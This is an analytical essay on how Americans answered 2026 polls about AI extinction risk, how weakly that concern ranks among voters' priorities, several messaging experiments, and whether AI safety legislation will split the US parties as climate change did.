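Congressional leaders can safely drop the extinction chapter from a safety bill if voters won't hold it against them. That depends on whether the public believes the warning, how high it ranks the danger among the country's problems, and whether anyone acts on the warning. People often confuse these three things when they cite polls. A voter can be sincere in telling one pollster that she is somewhat concerned about AI wiping out humanity, telling another that the country's biggest problem is prices, and then voting for whoever promises cheaper insurance.

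Prompted concern is the worry people express when a question names the danger. Salience is how prominent that danger is among everything else on their minds. Most AI polls measure prompted concern, and very few measure action.

### What people answer when pollsters raise the subject

The most quoted figure of the autumn comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. It found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

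In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The public therefore gives less weight to competition with China, Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown, than to the danger of losing control of AI, which he called a hoax.

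A CNN poll in September, described in The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* (2026), found that three-quarters of Americans felt more fearful than hopeful about AI's rapid growth. Nearly nine in 10 were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence. Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and CNN asked different questions and all found widespread worry, so one pollster's wording is unlikely to explain it. But some people may dislike AI because of electricity bills or fake videos without ever thinking about extinction.

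The 73 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because people can be concerned about a risk without expecting it to happen. Agreement falls quickly as respondents are asked to endorse stronger positions.

In mid-September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), written for the magazine The Argument, reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between May 29 and June 3 said it was *likely* that humanity would go extinct because of AI. When the same voters picked their two most important issues, 6 percent included AI. Gallup doesn't give respondents a list of issues to choose from.

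| What the question asks | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| Is there at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity? | Poll reported by Anadolu Agency, September 2026 | About two-thirds |
| Is human extinction because of AI likely? | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Is AI one of your top two issues? | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |
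| What is the country's most important problem? (computers or technology) | Gallup, July 2026 | Under 0.5% |

Timing could explain some of the drop, since the two highest figures came after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the others before it. But Jain asked the same people about both extinction and their priorities in the same week, so timing cannot explain the fall from 27 percent to 6 percent.

Even the 27 percent may include people who had never considered the matter until someone asked. In an earlier YouGov survey that listed nine things that might wipe out humanity, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do it, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons and a quarter for an alien invasion. These answers may be sincere, but they show how readily people will call a catastrophe somewhat likely when it appears on a questionnaire.

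*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, by Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), suggests that people think of AI extinction as an unlikely disaster. The researchers asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 dangers for likelihood and severity. Both groups rated existential dangers as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more severe. Voters thought the existential dangers were more likely than the experts did. The expert results are shaky because the researchers had to email 8,000 experts to get 120 volunteers. Still, the voters' ratings would explain how someone can worry about extinction without expecting it.

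When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, the danger Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano had all mainly warned about. Distrust of the industry may partly explain why more people worry about human misuse, since 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

On policy, the public looks closer to Dario Amodei than to MIRI. Quinnipiac found that 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent would require companies to meet independent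 safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Most people already think AI is moving too fast, so slower development is only a mild drawback. Support for the standards would probably be lower if the question mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead.

### Whether September changed their minds

Nobody can tell how September's alarm affected public opinion without earlier answers to the same question, and these are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most AI surveys measure opinion at only one point in time.

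Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 percent said more harm, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 percent. The March poll covered 1,397 adults, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and a two-point difference between samples of that size could easily be chance. The 11-point rise therefore came before Claude Mythos, the summer's break-ins and Coxon. But because the question is about daily life, someone who became terrified of superintelligence in September could still have answered that AI does more good, having found chatbots useful.

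Questions about the pace of AI show no jump either, although different pollsters asked them.

- In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 16 percent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- On May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found 71 percent saying too fast, 27 percent about right and 2 percent too slow, which leaves nobody unsure.
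- Three weeks later YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found 22 percent saying about right and 1 percent too slow. Between 59 and 71 percent of each party group, independents included, said too fast.
- In late September, AP-NORC found 64 percent.

Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents, 75 percent said "too quickly", so the September figure is, if anything, slightly lower than those from the spring. Differences in method could explain the gap or obscure a small rise, but they are unlikely to obscure a large one.

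Only YouGov has asked repeatedly about extinction itself. It asks how concerned people are, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth." On April 3, 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43 percent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024, it had fallen to 36 percent in a survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

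This is the best available measurement of how long belief lasts after an alarm fades. Over 20 months in which Washington largely lost interest, concern fell by 10 points but stayed above three-quarters of its original level. Belief declined slowly, as Resources for the Future found with pollution.

The decline also counts against the popular explanation that people become more afraid of AI as they get to know it. In YouGov's survey of the nine threats, 63 percent of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. If using AI caused the fear, the national figure should have risen during 2023 and 2024 as millions of people started using it. It is more likely that people already interested in AI both use it more and read more about its dangers.

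Concern has since recovered, though unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found in September 2026 that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while conservatives had barely moved. The 19-point rise is far too large to be chance, but these two polls don't show when in those three years it happened. A YouGov survey from March 2026 found that 41 percent were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race. Anyone who feared extinction from AI should have said yes to this too, so the share concerned about AI specifically was probably no higher. Some of the increase therefore seems to have come between March and September, a period that included the summer's break-ins, Coxon's resignation and months of campaigning.

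YouGov also headlined its poll of September 18–21 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Together, these results suggest that fear of extinction grew in 2026 while opinions on AI's pace and everyday effects stayed about where they had been in spring. Most people already thought AI was moving too fast before they heard a predicted date for human extinction.

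### What people name without a prompt

Every month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and interviewers sort the answers into categories. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone from July 1 to 19. The most common answer was poor leadership, at 28 percent, followed by immigration at 12 percent and inflation and the economy at 11 percent each. Less than half a percent gave an answer in the computers and technology category, where answers about AI would normally go.

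AI had not scored higher in any month since January, except in April, when it reached 1 percent. Anthropic announced Mythos that month, but a handful of extra people in one poll is not evidence of anything. Some fear of AI may also have been counted in other categories, since a person who expects to lose a job to software might say "jobs." There could not have been many such answers, because only 1 percent of people named unemployment in July.

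Gallup's July poll came before the September alarm, so it cannot show whether the alarm made a difference. Polls from the autumn give a partial answer. In early October, less than a month after Coxon quit, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation's importance to Americans had reached a new high in its polls. On October 29, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities. AI was not among them, but it could have risen tenfold from its July level without appearing in the main findings of either report.

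Jain's figures suggest that voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are about as likely as voters overall to rank it among their top two issues. Of all voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who did, or roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 6 percent of all voters. Because of rounding, the 7 percent figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 percent, but even at 11 percent, almost nine in 10 people who expected AI to end humanity thought at least two other issues mattered more.

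Some of those voters may not have meant it, and others may believe it but think no politician can do anything. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, more than trusted either one, so a frightened voter had no obvious candidate to support. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives.

Fear about jobs has the same weakness. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Yet in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that only 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Most people still expect the layoffs to happen to someone else. They can't as easily think that about extinction, which would spare nobody,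 so to feel safe from it they have to think it is far off or not believe in it.

Politicians can't always ignore an issue that ranks low. In the same July poll nobody named Social Security, the public pension program, as the country's top problem, yet few members of Congress would dare to cut it. Voters don't list it because nobody is taking it away. Jain makes a similar point about abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. However, people knew what they stood to lose with Social Security and abortion rights, and many had relied on them for decades, whereas there is not yet any protection against superintelligence for Congress to repeal. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make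 AI salient.

### Three experiments

Polls measure what people think, but they can't isolate the effect of a warning, because people who have heard many warnings differ in other ways from people who have heard few. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then rated their concern about various dangers. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to search the data for a favorable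 result.

Reading a few headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. But participants gave their ratings soon after reading, and giving a rating takes almost no effort. The experiments therefore do not show whether the concern lasts a week, or whether anyone would give up time to act on it.

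In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

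The survey used maximum difference scaling, which makes respondents choose between messages. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. On an ordinary rating scale, respondents could have called all 18 messages very important, as people tend to do in polls. A message scores zero if respondents pick it as the most compelling as often as the least.

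The jobs theme scored highest, followed by children, and weapons did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, but ranked only fourth with them.

The position of weapons deserves more attention than it has had. A message about AI and weapons of mass destruction is also a warning of catastrophe, and it did better than the messages on extinction. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to it. This matches Quinnipiac's finding that people fear human misuse more than autonomous agents, and it suggests that advocates of catastrophic-risk framing could lead with mass death and leave extinction for later. (The researchers do warn that tense world events may have raised the score.)

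The study has several weaknesses:

- It measured preferences between messages. A theme that comes last of six might still persuade many people, and one that comes first might persuade few.
- Respondents said what would move them, but nobody gave them anything to sign.
- Each theme depended on only three messages. One odd message about an AI therapist dragged down the whole mental health theme, which would have averaged zero without it. A better writer might have done more for extinction.
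- It took place almost a year before September 2026, when AI agents had not yet broken into anyone's systems and no alignment chief had put the odds of extinction above 10 percent.

All four researchers also work for organizations with a stake in how people talk about AI. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They had already argued for messages about everyday harms for other reasons, and they describe the test as validating their view. But they say extinction warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail.

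They offer three explanations for the failure: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble caring about things that don't connect with their own lives. The test was not designed to tell these apart, but search data fit the third fairly well. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the first AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported something any parent could imagine: teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

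Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a Soviet attack on Kansas, affected public opinion even though no such war had happened. Trippenbach and his co-authors reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings should work better once people can connect them to real events. The break-ins of 2026 are a much weaker example than Hiroshima, but people had nothing comparable to them in October 2025, so a repeat of the test should find a higher score for the theme.

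Only the third experiment counted real actions. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Giacomo Battiston and four co-authors surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and gave them the chance to sign petitions on Change.org. They found that people knew little about AI, were pessimistic about its effect on work and wanted government to intervene. Many were willing to sign, but seeing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation made people less likely to take part. The arguments also lowered support for the more extreme petitions, which reduced polarization.

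Politicians who keep quiet about AI may therefore be reading the public correctly. However, the study concerns jobs and income, so it offers no direct evidence about extinction warnings. A warning that everyone might die does not set workers against owners as an argument about automation does, so it may not put people off in the same way. A signature also takes less effort than almost any other political act, so people who refuse to sign will probably not march, and many signers will never do anything else.

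### Where the results conflict

All three experiments are consistent with the idea that opinions are easier to move than behavior. They disagree on two more specific points.

Trippenbach and his co-authors base part of their explanation on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing or avoiding them. But the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised readers' concern, so those readers did not simply dismiss the warnings. There is also some doubt about the theory, because Many Labs 4, a replication project involving 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of its classic results. People might still avoid the subject later, when they choose what to read or talk about, but the self-reference explanation needs fewer extra assumptions.

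The two studies also seem to conflict on jobs. Jobs ranked first in the American message test, but political arguments on the broader subject that included jobs reduced petition signing. The simplest explanation is that the message test asked people what they found compelling, while the petitions required them to act. The American researchers' focus groups are consistent with this. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain. An advocate who drops extinction for jobs may therefore win more agreement without getting more people to act. Neither study can rule out another explanation, that a short message about jobs works but a partisan argument undermines it.

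### What repeated measurement would settle

A better experiment would combine the strengths of these three. Researchers could randomly assign 6,000 adults to four groups of 1,500, which would read about extinction, AI-assisted weapons, jobs, or something unrelated to AI. Participants would then answer Gallup's open question before any question that mentioned AI, rate their concern about several dangers, and finally have the option to send a real email to their representative. The researchers would question the same people again after a week and after six months.

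If 4 percent of the unrelated group sent the email and 6 percent of the extinction group did, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. If concern rose but emails did not, Leicht would have good reason to doubt that a mass movement will form. If the extinction group was still more likely to write after six months, the advocates of candour would have their best evidence so far. Measuring after six months also matters because Congress rarely passes anything within a week of a public scare.

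Continuing the existing polls would be enough to measure the effect of September itself. Gallup can compare each month's answers to its open question, from September onward, with July's figure of under half a percent. In a sample of 1,200, a rise to 2 percent would mean about 24 people instead of fewer than six, which is enough to notice. Quinnipiac can repeat its question on human survival, which so far has only one reading, 73 percent. YouGov can ask its extinction question every few months, because with gaps of a year or more it is hard to tell whether a chatbot, a hacking scandal or a resignation caused a change.

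## Whether the issue will divide the parties

In 2023 conservatives and liberals were about equally concerned that AI could cause human extinction, with conservatives three points higher in a YouGov poll. By September 2026 liberals were 17 points higher. If that gap keeps growing, a law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI may pass only when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and the other party will want to repeal it, just as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

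Polls by party also show a gap. In YouGov's survey of September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. A week later, according to Labow, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a 22-point gap. When YouGov asked a similar question in early June, the party groups differed by at most 12 points. The pollsters and wording differ, so the gap may not have grown by 10 points, but the increase matches the trend among liberals and conservatives.

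Some of the gap between the parties may be about Trump rather than AI. Americans tend to be gloomier about the country when the other party holds the White House, and their views of the economy often flip soon after a new president takes over. A Democrat might fear superintelligence more in 2026 than in 2023 partly because Trump would be in charge of the response. If so, the gap should shrink under a Democratic president.

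Neither party yet has a lasting reputation for handling AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Ortutay and Sanders add that only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found a much bigger Democratic lead on AI, 42 to 29 percent, but it did not offer "neither" as an answer. It also found the Democrats ahead on all seven issues it asked about and 12 points ahead in the race for the House, so their 13-point lead on AI is about what their general popularity would give them on any issue.

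### How a new issue acquires sides

Most people take their position on an unfamiliar subject from politicians and groups they already trust. When a subject is new, those politicians and groups have not yet taken positions, so a Republican and a Democrat can agree on it without going against their parties. Political scientists disagree about what happens next. Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* contrasts two accounts of how the parties realigned after 1964. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that party leaders took opposite positions on race and voters followed them. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued that many voters already had consistent views and moved to the party that matched those views once the leaders had made their differences clear.

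If voters follow their leaders, Republicans should worry less about AI now that Trump has called the danger a hoax. If voters instead choose leaders who share their views, Republicans who distrust technology companies will keep their opinion and may look for other leaders. Ten days after Trump's post, about half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, which suggests he had not changed everyone's mind. But leaders usually take years to move opinion, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

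Jacobson and colleagues studied how AI becomes partisan. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, or about 2 percent. They also read testimony and compared votes in four cases of AI regulation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They looked for four triggers of party conflict: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which stakeholders get involved, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

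The survey is too small to rule out moderate differences between the parties. About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to nearly 20 points. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The answers predate ChatGPT and concern uses such as policing and hiring, not extinction. All four cases ended in laws, so they leave out any bill that party conflict killed. We therefore can't use the study to judge how much agreement is left in Congress in 2026, but the triggers are still a useful guide to what might destroy it.

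### The four triggers and catastrophic risk

The Idaho case shows most clearly how the definition of a problem can affect party support. In 2019 a Republican legislator, Greg Chaney, sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. Chaney then argued that nobody could see how the software worked. He dropped the requirement that it be free from bias, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois and Colorado, bills that focused on racial discrimination lost Republican votes.

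The extinction argument shares some advantages with Chaney's second argument. Extinction is a new problem, would kill voters of both parties, and does not revive an old dispute about race. Republicans have voted for laws that address it. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. Republican senators voted for it 21 to 0, and Republicans in the Assembly split 24 to 22.

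Trump has since defined the issue in far more partisan terms. In a September 14 post, which Solender (2026) links to in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, he called the danger a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Republicans who accept that comparison will see voting for AI safety as opposing Trump.

**Policy tool.** In the survey, 45 percent of legislators would support requiring companies to assess the risks of some AI products, with no clear difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 points less supportive of building government expertise. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus" in which Republicans accept them to head off stronger ones and Democrats accept them as a first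 step.

The proposals before Congress in September 2026 mostly fit this pattern.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar (unreleased) | Republican and Democrat | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Companies publish safety frameworks; three-year override of state laws on AI development |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Republican and Democrat | Government tests advanced AI, including for loss of control |
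| Lieu–Moran | Democrat and Republican | Compulsory kill switch; government can order a shutdown |
| Sanders–Casar | Independent and Democrat | Pause on advanced AI, ban on superintelligence, up to 20 years in prison |

The ban is the only one of these bills without a Republican sponsor. Republicans have otherwise sponsored light rules, except for the kill switch, which would give the government the power to turn models off. But a Democratic bill needs only one Republican sponsor to count as bipartisan. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he didn't see a solution that would get a vote (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

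Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as voices worth hearing on AI. In Colorado in 2021, a bill on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Insurers and chambers of commerce opposed it, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. A year later, a stricter bill, on facial recognition, won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a trade group and one from a young company with little lobbying experience.

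AI developers have since learned to lobby, but they disagree about what they want. Republicans who usually listen to business now hear one chief executive ask for a slowdown and an investor call the request a trick. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted companies to write their own rules first, some of which Congress could then make law. As long as the industry is divided, Republicans can support regulation without opposing business as a whole.

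AI divides legislators by party in some existing policy areas but not in others. Among legislators who answered the survey, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 and 31 percent for self-driving cars. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for looking for a policy area where a proposal will face less resistance.

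Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, test AI. Republicans can probably support a safety test more easily when a weapons laboratory runs it. Trahan and Obernolte chose the Commerce Department, and Lieu and Moran would give the shutdown power to Homeland Security. Data centers, by contrast, connect AI to environmental policy, where the parties already disagree. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats gave higher priority to limiting environmental harm from AI, and Republicans to economic growth and competition with China. Local opposition to data centers has come from both parties so far, but a national campaign that justified AI limits mainly on climate grounds would probably lose many of the Republicans.

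### Republicans disagree about whether there is a problem

Any federal AI law would need Trump's signature or a veto override, and he wants no new guardrails. Speaker Mike Johnson also thinks warnings of extinction are overstated. He opposes a moratorium because of China and says companies can slow down on their own if they want to. But he told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution," so he objects partly to the bills proposed so far.

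Senator Ted Cruz is harder to place because he blocked the AI Safety Board bill but was also working on the Thune–Klobuchar bill and trying to arrange a committee session on AI. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was more open than Trump or Johnson. Asked about frontier models, he said that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

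Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Anna Paulina Luna want the government to do more about AI. Bannon has called for compulsory approval of powerful models, and Luna for a special session. Hawley is sponsoring the testing bill and investigating existential risk. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) cites a Politico report that Hawley's campaign was exposing a split in the Republican Party. All three distrust large technology companies, and Bannon sees AI as another case of a few rich men deciding how everyone else will live.

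More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is unusual under a president who punishes dissent, but they were a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress. On September 15, a week after Coxon resigned, Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their regular policy lunch, according to several of them.

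### Democrats disagree about what to do

Few Democrats call the danger a hoax, although at least one senior House Democrat thinks Coxon is wrong. Democrats mainly disagree about how much to accept in a compromise. In June, Lori Trahan released her draft with Jay Obernolte, and a House Democratic commission led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO labor federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation among the opponents of the draft's override of state laws. In September, however, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

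Lieu had promised Jeffries a plan by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won the House. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, would accept a federal override of state laws only if the federal rules were strong and included independent tests. Bernie Sanders wants to go much further. Besides the ban, he has proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. Trump was receptive, saying in June that he would discuss public stakes with the industry.

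Other Democrats are friendlier to AI companies. Saunders divides politicians in each party into pro-AI and anti-AI wings. His pro-AI Democrats include Representative Ritchie Torres, California governor Gavin Newsom and New York legislator Alex Bores, along with the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that courts Democrats. But Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, and Newsom signed SB 53. A politician can want the country to use AI widely and still want rules against catastrophe, and Saunders's two categories don't account for this. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) avoids this problem by separating the AI safety camp from the populists of the left and the right.

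Both parties are divided internally. Democrats who agree there is a danger can bargain over how strong a law should be, but a Republican who wants any binding law has to contradict Trump first.

### What Sanders and Bannon share

On September 15, Sanders and Bannon spoke back to back at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that both demanded tougher restrictions on AI and attacked the power of the men who own the companies. Sanders said regulation was "as American as apple pie," and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs."

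Sanders and Bannon disagree about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wants to first "quarantine" the American industry from the Chinese Communist Party, ending chip sales and access to American technology, and then turn to rules at home.

Suppose Congress considered a bill to halt the training of larger models once China accepted the same limit and let inspectors check its data centers. Sanders could vote for it, but Bannon's allies would have to trust a Chinese promise and probably let foreign inspectors into American data centers in return. A bill requiring government approval before any company released a powerful model would suit them both much better because it would not depend on Beijing. The alliance is therefore most useful for passing rules on American companies and least useful for achieving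 the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

It is also better at stopping bills than at passing them, like the coalition behind the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws. Bannon holds no office, so his main contribution is to make it safer for Republicans to disagree with Trump. He can do that only while Republican voters see him as loyal to their movement.

### How climate change split the parties

The parties were not clearly divided on climate change at first, either. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." In 1990 the Senate voted 100–0 for a national program of research on global change, and in 1992 it approved the United Nations climate treaty without a recorded vote. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that just under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about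 three-quarters of Democrats and about four in 10 Republicans thought so. Eight House Republicans voted for a cap on carbon emissions in 2009, and none voted for the climate spending in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

The parties' early agreement on climate change was partly an illusion, because research and a treaty without binding limits placed almost no burden on anyone. Democrats and Republicans still voted together in 1997, when the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for the United States but not for developing countries such as China. Voters split later, as Congress began to argue over laws that would raise energy prices. AI legislation in 2026 is at a similar stage, with wide support for tests but no vote yet on anything that would force a company to stop work.

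Scholars have identified several causes of the climate split, and AI shares some of them.

| Cause | Climate change | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organized opposition | Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks | Investors such as Andreessen, but the leading developers are divided |
| Partisan messengers | Al Gore and other Democrats | Sanders and other Democrats, but also Bannon and Hawley |
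| A remedy one side dislikes | Carbon taxes and emission limits | Licenses and bans, though not tests by security agencies |
| Regional interests | Coal and oil jobs, largely in Republican states | AI companies in Democratic California, data centers in states of both kinds |

Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 books that doubted environmental problems and found that more than 90 percent had links to conservative think tanks. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula put more weight on Democrats' own messages. They found that news coverage of climate change increasingly featured Democratic politicians, and that Republican voters reacted against them. If this also holds for AI, Democrats could make the issue more partisan by talking about it more. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that Barack Obama was privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority. His private urging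 may help pass a bill in 2027, but a public campaign led by him would give Republicans an easy reason to oppose it.

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested whether a proposed remedy affects belief in the problem. They gave Republicans a scientific statement about rising temperatures, paired with a policy to address them. Only 22 percent accepted the statement when the policy was government regulation, but 55 percent did when it was free-market technology. Some Republicans may likewise find extinction less believable when the person warning about it also wants a ban or public ownership. They might take the same warning more seriously if it came from Hawley, with a proposal for a weapons laboratory to run the tests.

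It is risky to predict from the partisan split over climate change whether AI risk will divide the parties. Temperatures rose slowly for decades while the parties hardened their positions, but one serious AI accident could change the debate in a week. AI experts also still disagree about the chance of catastrophe, whereas climate scientists came to agree even as politicians split. A politician who doubts the warnings about AI can therefore cite an expert such as Yann LeCun.

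### What to watch for by 2028

By the 2028 election, several things would show whether AI was following climate change.

- **The gap on identical questions.** AP-NORC's 22-point gap on whether AI is moving too fast is a good baseline. A gap of 35 points, about the size of the climate gap in 2008, would be strong evidence of polarization, especially if Republican worry had fallen.
- **Trust in the parties.** If the Republicans and Democrats who now doubt their own party on AI lined up behind it, the issue would have acquired sides even if their level of fear had not changed.
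- **Cosponsors.** One Republican name on a bill means little. Twenty Republican cosponsors on a bill with compulsory tests would mean a good deal, and their disappearance from later versions would be a warning.
- **A vote to override a veto.** Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, so they can send Trump a bill without Republican leaders' help if they can get past a filibuster. If he vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, and every Republican would have to choose between the bill and the president in public.
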